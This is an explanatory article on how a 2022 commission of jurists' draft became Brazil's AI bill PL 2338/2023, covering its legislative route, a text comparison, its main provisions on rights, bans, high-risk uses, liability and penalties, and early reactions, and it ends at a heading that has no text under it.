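# How the Jurists' Draft Became Brazil's AI Bill, PL 2338/2023

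## The three earlier bills and the commission of jurists

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it in May 2023. The text began as a draft written in 2022 by a commission of 18 legal experts at the Senate's request. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the commission. He is a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the court that makes the final decision on most questions of federal law.

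In Brazil, a PL (*projeto de lei*) is an ordinary bill, which must pass both houses of Congress, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. In committee, one member, the rapporteur (*relator*), studies the bill and writes a report with a proposed text. If the rapporteur wants changes too extensive to make easily by amendment, the proposal is a substitute (*substitutivo*), a complete new text that replaces one or more bills. The jurists' job was to prepare a substitute for three AI bills already before the Senate.

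### Three bills made mostly of principles

Senator Styvenson Valentim wrote PL 5051/2019, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote PL 21/2020, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo wrote PL 872/2021, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. All three bills contained many principles but few duties. A principle such as non-discrimination sets a goal for everyone who builds or uses an AI system, but it does not specify which company must run which test, who checks the result, or what happens when nobody does.

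The model was international. In May 2019 Brazil's government adhered to the AI recommendation of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies, which rests on five broad principles such as transparency and accountability. Valentim's bill followed that September with a similar list, as García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, recount. (Both work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, and Venturini was herself a speaker at one of the commission's hearings.)

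Bismarck's bill got furthest. The Chamber passed a ten-article text in September 2021 after only three public hearings, using an urgency procedure that lets it skip many of the usual steps. According to García and Venturini, it was the first AI bill in Latin America to reach a vote of a full chamber. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian organisations, had objected before the vote. It contrasted the few months of debate with the four years spent on the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on internet users' rights, and complained that the bill had no concrete instruments for dealing with systems that put people at risk.

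Bismarck kept the bill short on purpose, as he explained at the commission's first meeting on 30 March 2022 (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He wanted a text of principles with a few parameters, without trying to foresee everything AI involves, to leave room for patents, university research and new wealth. Some of the jurists shared at least the worry behind this approach. Cueva said the same morning that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet formulated. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar on the commission, warned that AI still lacked the settled concepts that lawmakers had for the Marco Civil and for the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law.

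By mid-May the argument had gone the other way. Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, summed up four days of public hearings on 18 May, in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), and her case turned on who has to use the law. Principles can guide judges very well, she said, but they do not always work as well for companies and developers, who need obligations and procedures. The hearings had produced particulars:

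- The researcher Maria Cecília Oliveira pointed out that none of the three bills laid down a procedure for assessing risk.
- Tarcizio Silva, who spoke on algorithmic racism, asked for means of enforcement as well as principles.
- Specialists in civil liability attacked one of the few hard rules in PL 21/2020, which made fault the main basis for compensation, so that a victim would ordinarily have to prove that somebody had done wrong.
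- If several agencies were to share enforcement, somebody would have to coordinate them, and the bills provided no mechanism for that.

Mendes reported near-consensus across all twelve panels on the need for concrete rules. This was the rapporteur's own reading of speakers the commission had invited, not a poll. But some of those speakers had reasons to prefer a light law. Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva's written speech for the delivery of the draft, lists representatives of the banking federation, the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta. Mendes also reported open disputes on other points, including whether AI needed its own liability regime and whether one central agency should enforce the law, which makes the agreement she reported somewhat easier to believe.

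### Eighteen jurists, and a letter about who was missing

The Senate began processing the three bills jointly on 3 February 2022, so that one substitute bill could replace them all. On 17 February, Pacheco created the commission by Act No. 4 (Senado Federal, 2022). Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was already the Senate's rapporteur for the AI bills, had suggested it. Pacheco had also used commissions of jurists for other subjects; they advise the Senate but cannot pass or amend legislation.

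The commission had 16 members besides Cueva and Mendes, a professor at the University of Brasília. Several came from data protection. Doneda had helped draft the LGPD, Miriam Wimmer worked at the national data protection authority, Fabrício da Mota Alves sat with Doneda on the national data protection council, and Bruno Bioni also came from the field. Claudia Lima Marques specialized in consumer law, and Juliano Maranhão had been lecturing on AI since the 1990s. At the first meeting, Filipe Medon spoke on liability, Mariana Valente on copyright in training data, and Clara Iglesias Keller on the weakness of self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake. Frederico Quadros D'Almeida and Victor Marcel Pinheiro were on the Senate's staff. The other members were Ana Frazão, Georges Abboud, Estela Aranha, Thiago Sombra and Wederson Siqueira.

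The commission's members were all lawyers, which Maranhão evidently saw as a limitation. He told the first meeting that the subject was interdisciplinary and that the hearings would need to include computer scientists, engineers and social scientists.

In February 2022, while the commission was still taking shape, more than 50 civil society organisations wrote to the Senate's presidency to object that its members did not reflect the diversity of Brazil's population, since none of the jurists were Black or Indigenous. *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), by the education rights group Ação Educativa, records two further complaints, that the choice of members had ignored regional balance and the interests of people affected by AI products.

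Pacheco did not change the membership after the criticism, but the critics did get public hearings. Reports from the time, which García and Venturini cite, described the call for hearings as a response to the criticism. At the first meeting, Cueva asked for as many sectors and voices as possible, with divergent views, and called this fundamental to the legitimacy of the discussion, though he did not mention the letter. The hearings may well have happened anyway, given the complaints about how fast the Chamber had moved.

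Ação Educativa considers the commission's lack of diversity partly remedied by the hearings, because the speakers were a broader and more diverse group than the members. The commission's final report claims speakers of "multiple racial and gender identities", but García and Venturini found that the Senate had published no data to support this, so nobody can properly check the speakers' racial diversity. Their geographic diversity was poor. Of the 50 hearing participants in García and Venturini's breakdown by city, 40 belonged to institutions in São Paulo, Brasília or Rio de Janeiro. Speakers also had much less influence than the jurists, who wrote the draft. For instance, speakers asked for a ban on facial recognition in public security, but the jurists chose to make its use depend on a future federal law.

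### Hearings, seminar, drafting

The commission had 120 days and a three-stage plan, with two stages devoted largely to gathering views. It held twelve hearing panels on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022, with about 60 speakers and more than 20 hours of discussion. The panels began with why and how to regulate AI, moved on to its economic effects and risks, then to bias, transparency and the right to human review, and ended with liability, enforcement and tools for innovation. The Senate broadcast all the panels and kept the recordings online.

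The commission also accepted written contributions from anyone and counted 102 of them (García and Venturini count 103). Academics were the largest group among the hearing speakers, at 41 percent, but the private sector led the written round with 35 percent, nearly all of it through business associations. Civil society organisations supplied 18 percent, and trade unions sent nothing. García and Venturini attribute the gap partly to money and staff, which is plausible because an open call is easier to answer for organisations that can spare a lawyer.

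On 9 and 10 June the commission held an international seminar of seven panels. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two officials of the European Commission, which had proposed an AI law that was then going through the EU's institutions. Of the 26 speakers, 13 came from the United States, 11 from Europe, one from Latin America outside Brazil, one from Africa and none from Asia. Bioni had hoped in March for lessons from the global South as well as the North, but the seminar can have offered few from the South. The commission could also draw on a comparative study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries, most of which are also in the global North.

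For the drafting, the commission split into five subgroups, which Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of the final meeting on 6 December, lists by subject:

1. concepts, foundations and principles
2. rights and rules of governance
3. risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a system's dangers and of the measures against them
4. measures to encourage innovation
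5. supervision and enforcement

Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated the subgroups. Each subgroup studied its subject and proposed chapters, and Mendes put the chapters together. The commission had planned to finish on 12 August, but in July it received another 120 days.

### The vote and the delivery

The commission approved the report on 1 December 2022. Mendes presented it by video from Germany, with a cold and a bad connection, and Cueva suspended the meeting for five minutes so that she could recover her voice. He then asked for comments, but nobody had any, and the commission voted immediately. According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Mendes said afterwards that nobody had dissented, and that the members had not even imagined they could reach unanimity.

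Frazão had predicted in March that the members would agree on the aims and disagree on how to reach them. Any disagreement took place out of public view. Cueva said on 6 December that everyone had voiced opinions "intensely" in the internal meetings and very little in the public ones. So the vote shows that all the members were willing to accept the text, but it gives little idea of what each of them gave up. Cueva described the result as perhaps an average of the members' opinions. Sombra said that drafting the text had inevitably involved some choices and that it would need further debate and changes in Congress.

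Maranhão explained publicly on 1 December that the commission had dealt only with the relations between providers and operators of AI systems, their users and the people affected. It had left AI's environmental impact, its effect on jobs and how to direct investment to later policy and perhaps later laws.

The text still needed small formal adjustments when the members voted, Cueva said, and the Senate would release it only after the formal delivery the following week. Doneda missed the meeting because of illness, but several colleagues thanked him directly, believing that he was listening. He died before the delivery. On 6 December the members dedicated the work to him, and Bioni read out the closing passage of the commission's explanatory statement, which came from Doneda's speech at the first meeting. In it, Doneda called for rules that put the human being at the centre and make AI easier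 to adopt by reducing risk and giving legal certainty.

Cueva said that day that the members all hoped they had erred neither by too much nor by too little. He had described the same fear on 1 December, and it fits the two dangers the commission had discussed since March. One was writing another list of principles like the one the Chamber had passed, and the other was fixing rules for a technology whose problems were still partly unknown. In his written speech, he accordingly described a balance that regulates "without suffocating". This was a modest description of a draft with bans, duties and penalties and just over 40 articles, four times as many as in PL 21/2020.

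Other members were less restrained. Alves thought the draft had perhaps even greater legitimacy than the Chamber's bill, because the commission had heard so many specialists, academics and parts of government. Medon thought Brazil could become a reference for the global South. Bioni called the accompanying report a library on AI. It ran to more than 900 pages because it detailed the hearings and contributions and explained each choice in the draft.

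Pacheco received his copy on 6 December. Two days later the Senate sent the report for publication, ordered that it be attached to the three bills and declared the commission's work finished. The draft was meant to replace those bills, but it was still only advice. A senator would have to introduce it as a bill, and both houses would have to pass it, before it could become law.

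## How Pacheco filed the draft as a new bill

The jurists' text remained advice for almost five months, until Pacheco filed it as a bill under his own name on 3 May 2023. It became PL 2338/2023. The Senate's official history of the bill (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*) and the law firm Azevedo Sette both give this filing date.

After Pacheco filed the bill, the Senate registered the text, sent it for publication and listed it as awaiting a decision on its next step. That decision belonged to the Senate's presidency, the office Pacheco held. The next entry in the bill's history is from 13 July, more than two months later, when Senator Jorge Kajuru asked the Senate to process it together with PL 21/2020 and the bills already joined to that one, and with PL 5691/2019, which would create a national AI policy. The presidency agreed on 16 August, the day after the Senate had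 approved a special committee on the subject.

### Pacheco's case for the bill

After its articles, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) gives a justification of about four pages, which is the author's written case for the bill. It opens with the history of the earlier bills and the commission's work. Pacheco names all 18 jurists, marking Doneda's name "in memoriam", and also names three Senate staff members who had supported them.

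Pacheco thanks the jurists for their time and dedication, and for sharing "the final text, which I now present". This is his plainest statement of where the bill came from, and it suggests that he filed the commission's text unchanged. A few paragraphs later he writes more loosely that the initiative rests on the commission's conclusions, which would leave room for changes. Only a comparison of the two texts can show which description is more accurate.

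Pacheco then gives the bill a "double objective". The first part is to establish rights for what he calls the most vulnerable link, the individual whom AI systems already affect every day. His examples include recommended content, targeted advertising, and decisions on whether somebody qualifies for credit or a public programme. The second part is to give the people who build and use the systems the legal certainty to innovate, through governance tools and a supervising authority that would make the law's interpretation more predictable.

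From there he claims that there is no "trade-off" (he uses the English word) between protecting rights, work and human dignity and promoting the economic order and new value chains. He calls this a premise and does little to support it. The justification has no estimate of what compliance would cost a company or how much investment legal certainty might attract. His closest approach to an argument is that regulation would vary with risk. People would have a right to information whenever they deal with an AI system, but they could contest a decision or ask for human intervention only where the system affects them significantly, and the strictest governance duties would apply only to high-risk systems. If that works, it keeps compliance costs low for most systems. But this supports the weaker claim that the trade-off is small, and it offers the least reassurance to the companies with the most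 duties.

The passage on copyright, near the end, has held up less well than the rest. In it, Pacheco writes that the bill adapts copyright to the idea that data should be a common good and should therefore circulate for training machines, though without harm to rights holders. In April 2024, associations of newspapers, broadcasters and the music business wrote to the Senate asking for provisions to protect creators. By November 2026, the bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

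Some of the justification may not be Pacheco's own. Its double objective has a clear precedent in the Doneda passage that closes the commission's explanatory statement, which pairs much the same two aims. Pacheco also writes the history and the thanks in the first person but describes the bill's content impersonally, and in that impersonal part he once calls the bill a *minuta*, a draft. The word fits what the commission had to prepare and is slightly odd for a bill that a senator is filing. It may mean that he took over some of the jurists' explanatory text, but it is weak evidence because a Senate official could have chosen the same word independently.

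He ends by asking his fellow senators to help improve the proposal.

### Why the choice of a new bill mattered

Pacheco had asked the commission for a substitute to three pending bills. He could have let the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, present the text as that substitute. Instead he filed it as a new bill, which gave it a different route through Congress under Article 65 of the Constitution.

Under Article 65, when one house passes a bill, the other reviews it. The reviewing house can approve the bill, which sends it to the president for signature, or reject it, which ends it. If the reviewing house amends the bill, it returns to the house where it began, which makes Congress's final decision on the changes. A substitute counts as an amendment, however much of the original it replaces.

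The two routes for the jurists' text would have run as follows:

- **As a substitute to PL 21/2020.** The Chamber had already passed this bill, so the Senate was the reviewing house. If the senators had replaced its ten articles with the jurists' text, the bill would have gone back to the Chamber. The deputies could then have accepted the Senate's version or kept the one they passed in 2021.
- **As a new Senate bill.** The Senate votes first and the Chamber reviews. If the deputies change the text, it comes back to the Senate, and the senators can accept the changes or keep their own version.

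The second route therefore gives the Senate the last word on any disagreement between the houses. In the justification, Pacheco does not give this or any other reason for filing a new bill. He goes straight from the delivery of the jurists' draft to "the present initiative". His request for the special committee, a few months later, does not give a reason either. He called the jurists' text an *anteprojeto de lei*, a preliminary draft of a law, in the May justification, but a draft substitute in the request.

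If Pacheco wanted the Senate to keep the last word, that would explain why he avoided PL 21/2020, but not why he needed a new bill. Two of the three earlier bills, Valentim's and Vital do Rêgo's, had also begun in the Senate, so under Article 65 a substitute to either of them would have taken the same route as PL 2338.

From August 2023 the Senate processed Pacheco's bill together with the older ones, and in principle it could still have put its final text into PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill. The senators chose PL 2338 in December 2024, when they passed it and shelved PL 21/2020.

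Pedro Ramos, a law professor at Ibmec and a law firm partner with technology companies among his clients, discussed the new start in an article carried by RedeGN, written after the Senate approved the special committee. He notes that PL 21/2020 had already passed the Chamber and reached the Senate, yet the jurists did not explain, at least in their final report, why a new bill from scratch was preferable. He mentions several possible explanations, including rivalry between legislators and growing hostility to big technology companies, but offers no evidence for them, and he accepts that the choice was legitimate.

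His observation is useful, but he seems to put the question to the wrong people. The commission's job was to write a full replacement text, so it had no particular need to explain why it had not kept PL 21/2020. Pacheco decided to file that text as a separate bill months after the jurists had finished their report, so the explanation would have had to come from him.

### Request No. 722 and the temporary committee

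Pacheco then proposed, in Request No. 722/2023 (Senado Federal's *Requerimento Nº de 2023* (2023)), a temporary committee of 13 senators and 13 alternates, with up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. He listed five bills (the three earlier ones, PL 5691/2019 and his own) and suggested that any new bills on regulating AI go to the same committee. He praised the commission's "splendid" work, singling out Cueva and Mendes, and wrote that the senators now had to examine the bills and consolidate them as far as possible.

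The Senate approved the request on 15 August 2023 and named the members the same day. Valentim and Vital do Rêgo, who had each introduced one of the earlier bills, both got seats and so would help decide what replaced those bills. On 17 August the committee, known as the CTIA, elected Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes as vice-chair. Viana named Gomes, who had already been handling the AI bills, as rapporteur.

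PL 2338 was the last of the five bills in the request, but the committee's proposed work plan gave it more prominence. The plan, which appears in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), the agenda for 12 September, describes PL 2338 as the most mature legislative proposal on the subject so far and spends most of its introduction on it. It also makes the commission's material the first thing to study. In practice, the jurists' text had become the senators' starting point, although nothing obliged them to keep it. Pontes, the vice-chair, offered the first amendment, a complete substitute for PL 2338, in November.

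The plan allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions and 15 for writing the report. The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The first covered the jurists' report, and Mendes, Alves, Sombra, Maranhão and Bioni spoke. The rest of the work took far longer than planned. Gomes delivered his first report in June 2024 and revised it several times, and the committee held more hearings that July and September. It approved a text on 5 December 2024, almost sixteen months after the Senate had given it 120 days to finish. The news site Brasil de Fato counted nearly 200 amendments by then, and reported that the committee approved the text by a symbolic vote, without counting individual votes, after the party groups had reached a deal.

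### From the Senate to the Chamber

The full Senate passed the committee's substitute for PL 2338 on 10 December 2024, with four senators on record against it, and shelved PL 21/2020 and six other bills the same day. It sent the bill to the Chamber for review on 17 March 2025. In early June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, still wanted a special committee to vote by 9 June and the bill to reach the floor by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote and said that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The talks mattered because, under Article 65, the Senate could refuse the deputies' changes. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was also still writing his report (Correio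 do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026)). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), and on 5 November Caldero still placed it there.

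## What the bill kept from the draft and what it changed

Pacheco kept almost all of the jurists' draft, which appears in full in the commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). His bill has the same 45 articles in the same order, under the same nine chapters. Of his two descriptions of the bill, "the final text, which I now present" is therefore the accurate one. Between December and May, somebody corrected the grammar, tidied the numbering and shortened a few phrases, but no article gained or lost a rule.

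The only edit that might matter in court is in Article 18, which sets out nine criteria for adding new uses of AI to the regulated lists. One criterion is a high potential for harm, which the draft described as "material and moral" and the bill describes as "material or moral". In Brazilian law, moral damage is harm other than financial loss, such as distress or injury to reputation. Read strictly, the draft required both kinds of harm, while the bill requires only one. The practical difference is small, because a new use has to meet only one of the nine criteria, and a harmful system would usually meet another, such as a negative effect on people's rights. The change may be just a copy editor's correction.

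The other edits are of the following kinds:

| Place | Jurists' draft | Bill as filed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 18, third criterion | Harm "material and moral" | Harm "material or moral" | Possibly substance |
| Art. 17, item II | Access to schools "and" vocational training | Access to schools "or" vocational training | Wording |
| Art. 5, last paragraph | "these rights" | "the rights described" in the article's opening text | Wording |
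| Arts. 18 and 39 | Items with letters | Items with Roman numerals | Form |
| Art. 36, penalties | Numbered I, II, III, V, IV, VI | Numbered I to VI | Form |
| Chapter VIII | Two sections numbered III | Sections III and IV | Form |

### Shared mistakes

The two texts also share drafting mistakes. These are better evidence of copying than shared rules, since two careful drafters might settle on the same rule but would hardly make the same slips:

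- Article 32 has two paragraphs that are each labelled "sole paragraph".
- Article 24 leaves the competent authority to decide how often companies must update their impact assessments, and Article 25 repeats the rule.
- Article 30 starts a numbered list of things that developers and operators may do, but the list has only an item I.
- Article 24 has a plural noun with a singular adjective ("autoridades competente"), and the last sentence of Article 23 ends in a semicolon.

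Other mistakes were corrected before the filing, including a misspelling of "elegibilidade" and a grammatical error in the title of Chapter VII. Whoever prepared the bill evidently proofread the draft but did not rework it.

In *Parecer*, his report to the temporary committee, Gomes (2024) wrote that Pacheco's bill used the jurists' draft "em grande medida" (to a large extent). That understates how closely the bill's articles follow the draft, but it fits the justification better, since Pacheco made cuts and rewrote text there.

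Even so, much of the justification comes from the explanatory statement that the jurists placed before their draft. The "double objective", the "most vulnerable link", the premise that there is no "trade-off" and the passage on data as a common good all appear there in nearly the same words. The jurists also wrote of a *minuta de substitutivo*, a draft substitute, which explains the stray *minuta* in Pacheco's version.

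Pacheco cut a sentence that calls racism central among Brazil's structural inequalities and another that warns against transplanting foreign rules into Brazil. He also cut the jurists' explanations of the rules on police biometrics and data mining. He left the corresponding articles unchanged, so the cuts changed the argument for the bill but not its legal effect.

### Definitions, principles and rights

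The provisions described from here on are the same in both texts, apart from the small edits above.

Article 4 defines an AI system as a computer system, with some degree of autonomy, designed to infer how to reach a given set of objectives. The system uses machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation, or both. It works on data from machines or humans to produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that can influence a virtual or real environment. This broad definition covers older systems built on logical rules as well as those that learn from data.

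The duties apply to two kinds of "AI agent", which here means a person or organisation. A provider develops a system to put on the market or use in its own service, under its own name or brand. An operator uses a system for its own benefit, except in personal, non-professional activity. In Senado Federal's transcript of the 1 December 2022 meeting, Mendes explained that some foreign documents call the operator a "user". The jurists avoided that word because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer.

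Article 3 has twelve principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. self-determination and freedom of choice
3. human participation and effective human oversight
4. non-discrimination
5. justice, equity and inclusion
6. transparency and explainability
7. reliability, robustness and information security
8. due process and the chance to contest a decision
9. traceability of decisions
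10. accountability and full compensation for damage
11. prevention, precaution and mitigation of systemic risks
12. avoidance of harm, with methods in proportion to legitimate aims

A list like this would have fit in the three earlier bills but, unlike in those bills, most of the principles return later as duties. Transparency, for example, becomes a list of facts that a company must disclose before someone uses its system.

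Article 5 gives people affected by AI six rights. They have a right to know beforehand that they are dealing with an AI system, and a right to have its decisions, recommendations or predictions explained. They can contest results that have legal effects or significantly affect their interests. They have a right to human participation in decisions, taking account of the context and the state of the technology. They also have a right to non-discrimination, including the correction of biases, and a right to privacy and data protection.

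Mendes stressed that these rights do not depend on a system's risk category. Under Article 10, a person can ask for human review of a significant decision, but the operator can refuse if it proves that human review is impossible. It must then find another effective way to reconsider the decision. The stricter Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision when it could endanger life or have effects that are hard to reverse.

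### Bans, police biometrics and the high-risk list

The bill regulates two categories of AI use. It bans uses that pose an excessive risk and imposes extra duties on high-risk uses.

Article 14 bans three uses of AI. The first is subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways that harm their health or safety. The second is exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same effect. The third is social scoring by public bodies, in which a universal score based on people's behaviour or personality determines their access to goods, services or public policies.

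The third ban does not cover private companies, and it applies only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so a public body could argue that its scheme is neither. Article 14 prohibits only the implementation and use of the banned systems, but Article 36 also penalizes developing and supplying them. This makes it unclear which article a company would break by building a banned system without deploying it. Senator Alessandro Vieira later proposed extending the ban to development and distribution, and Gomes accepted the change in June 2024, according to Senado Federal.

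Article 15 would let police use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition on street cameras, only with both a specific federal law and a court's authorisation connected with an individual criminal case. The police could also use it only to pursue crimes with a maximum prison sentence above two years, to search for victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress. An official would have to review each match before acting on it. The jurists did not explain how police could get a judge's authorisation while a crime was in progress, and Pacheco did not resolve this.

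The high-risk list in Article 17 has fourteen uses. Five concern the work of courts, police and other authorities:

- the administration of justice
- criminal investigation and public security
- the analysis of large sets of crime data
- investigations by administrative authorities
- migration and border control

The other nine are critical infrastructure, education, the hiring and management of workers, access to essential services, credit rating, emergency services, health care, biometric identification, and autonomous vehicles where they could injure people.

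Mendes said that this was a closed list, not a set of examples, so that companies could be fairly sure which systems it covered. But Article 18 lets the authority add new uses after consulting the relevant sector's regulator, holding a public consultation and hearing, and studying the likely effects. The authority can also add to the excessive-risk list, and so ban a use without a new vote in Congress. This keeps the law adaptable but gives companies less of the certainty that Mendes wanted. Senator Carlos Viana, the temporary committee's chair, later tried to delete Article 18, but Gomes rejected his amendment.

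### Duties, liability and penalties

The provider of any AI system must make a preliminary assessment of its risk before putting it on the market or into service. If the system is high-risk, the provider and operator must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The professionals who do this need technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and they must be able to work independently. The authority can decide when they must come from outside the company.

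The assessment has four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them and monitoring the system. It must record, among other things, the system's benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, and the risk that remains after precautions. Where the harm could be irreversible, the assessors must also consider incomplete or even speculative evidence. They must update the assessment throughout the system's life, with some public participation. The conclusions go into a public database, though companies can keep trade secrets out of it.

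The weak point is the first step, in which providers classify their own systems. The authority can correct a wrong classification and punish a false assessment, but only if it notices them. A provider that calls a system low-risk only has to keep a record. Public bodies face a stricter rule and must publish their preliminary assessments whatever the risk. If they cannot remove or substantially reduce a high-risk system's dangers, they must stop using it. Private companies face no equivalent rule, and Gomes later rejected an amendment by Vieira that would have created one.

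Article 27 makes providers and operators pay in full for the damage they cause, however autonomous the system was. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, they are strictly liable, each for its share in the damage, so a victim does not have to prove fault. For all other systems, fault is presumed, and the provider or operator must prove that it was not at fault. In either case, it escapes liability if it shows, for example, that the victim or a third party was solely to blame. The Consumer Protection Code continues to apply to consumers.

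This was a clear move away from PL 21/2020, which emphasized fault. It also seems to have been hard to agree on. Palhares and Villela (2023) reported in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, a law firm's note on the draft, that the jurists were not unanimous on liability. Palhares and Villela gave no source, but their account is compatible with the unanimous vote.

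Under Article 32, the executive would name a competent authority to enforce the law. Mendes argued for a central body on practical grounds, since somebody has to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies comply. The authority would also issue detailed rules and coordinate with sector regulators. But neither the draft nor the bill guarantees its independence or budget, and the executive would be choosing its own supervisor.

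The penalties in Article 36 range from a warning to the permanent suspension of a system. A private company can be fined up to 2 percent of its revenue in Brazil, or its group's revenue there, capped at R$50 million for each infraction. For excessive-risk systems, a fine is the minimum penalty, and a company must also suspend its activities in part or in full.

The measures to encourage innovation include regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, and an exception to copyright. Article 42 lets research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries use works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections for patterns. They may not simply reproduce the work, use more of it than they need, compete with its normal sale or unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests. Another paragraph extends the exception to "other analytical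 activities", provided that access to the works was lawful and nobody communicates them to the public. This could plausibly cover a commercial AI developer, and the article does not require the developer to pay.

### How the rules would apply to a bank's credit score

When the jurists delivered their draft, one of them, Bioni, mentioned loan decisions among the automated processes that affect people every day (Senado Federal, *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Suppose the bill had become law as filed and a bank had built a system to score loan applicants.

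The bank would be both provider and operator, because it developed the system and uses it in its own service. Its preliminary assessment would be short, since credit rating is on the high-risk list. It would then have to do the impact assessment and send both assessments to the authority. It would also need to document how the system works, log its operation, test its accuracy, check the data for discriminatory biases, and put people in charge who can override the result.

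A bank must tell a loan applicant beforehand that the decision is automated, what kinds of personal data the system uses and what part humans play. If the bank refuses the loan, she can ask for a free explanation. The bank has 15 days to reply and can extend this once by another 15 if the case is complex. Its answer must cover the system's logic, the data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight they had in her case. It must also tell her how to contest the decision.

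If the explanation shows that the system counted a debt she had already paid, she can have the record corrected and ask for a human to review the refusal. The bank must then reconsider, but it does not have to lend her the money. If the mistake caused her a loss, she can claim compensation without proving fault. As a consumer, she can also rely on the Consumer Protection Code.

The bill protects trade secrets when a company publishes its impact assessment or gives out technical information about a high-risk system, but the article on explanations includes no such protection. The bank might still argue that the weights in its scoring formula are confidential, and the authority or a court would have to decide how much the customer could see.

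If the bank ignored her request, she could go to court, or to the authority if a complaint to the bank had not resolved the matter. For a bank with R$1 billion in Brazilian revenue, after taxes, the maximum fine would be R$20 million. Above R$2.5 billion in revenue, the fine would be capped at R$50 million, so larger banks would risk a smaller share of their revenue. A bank with R$10 billion would pay at most 0.5 percent. These maximums are per infraction, and the authority would have to consider the bank's good faith, its cooperation and the seriousness of the harm.

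Credit did not stay on the high-risk list. Viana proposed removing it, and Gomes partly accepted that amendment in his June 2024 report. Vieira wanted to restore credit rating, with an exception for fraud detection, but Gomes rejected this. Under Gomes's version, the bank would no longer have had to treat its system as high-risk just because it scored borrowers.

### What both texts left out

Pacheco added nothing on jobs, the environment or investment, the subjects Maranhão had listed as left out. Article 2 does include protecting the environment and respecting labour rights among the bill's foundations, companies must report incidents that seriously damage the environment, and systems for hiring or managing workers are high-risk. But the bill creates no duty to limit the energy a system uses, and it provides no help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and no public money for Brazilian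 research or companies. Senators later tried to fill some of these gaps, and by June 2024 Gomes had accepted an amendment on training workers and part of another on public funding.

The gap on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, is harder to excuse. The bill addresses these systems in one sentence of Article 13, which requires their providers to include the intended purposes or applications in the preliminary assessment, with reference to the high-risk list. The bill does not define such systems or set any other duty specific to them. A provider that did not intend its model for any of the fourteen uses on that list could apparently treat it as low-risk, and the heavier duties would then fall on whichever company adapted it for, say, hiring.

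The definition of an AI system does not fit a chatbot or an image generator very well either. The outputs it lists, "predictions, recommendations or decisions", do not obviously include an essay or a picture, though a court might read those terms broadly.

The jurists had little chance to deal with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, the day before they voted on their report. Pacheco filed the bill five months later, when the chatbot was already famous, and left the sentence unchanged. By June 2024 the senators were working on a text that defined generative AI and set separate duties for general-purpose systems.

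## First reactions from government, industry and civil society

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, published a letter supporting the bill on 14 June 2023, six weeks after Pacheco filed it. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) of Lapin, a research group in the coalition, followed with a longer technical note in August. Many companies and public bodies gave their views at the temporary committee's hearings later that year. Eighty people had spoken by the last hearing, on 1 November, according to Senado Federal's *14ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

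In the transcript of 17 October, Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, complained that early critics had given him many warnings but no specific point to change. He had talked for five minutes with one critic who could not say what the solution would be. Speakers at the next hearings raised many specific points.

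Seven of the people who spoke about the text in October had helped to write it. Mendes, Alves, Bioni, Maranhão and Sombra presented the commission's work on 17 October. Bioni had also founded and directed Data Privacy Brasil, and Maranhão was a director of an institute that runs a forum on responsible AI with companies from across Brazilian industry. The other two, Miriam Wimmer and Estela Aranha, supported the bill on behalf of the government, Wimmer as a director of the data protection authority, the ANPD, and Aranha as the justice ministry's special adviser on digital rights.

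### Detailed rules or principles

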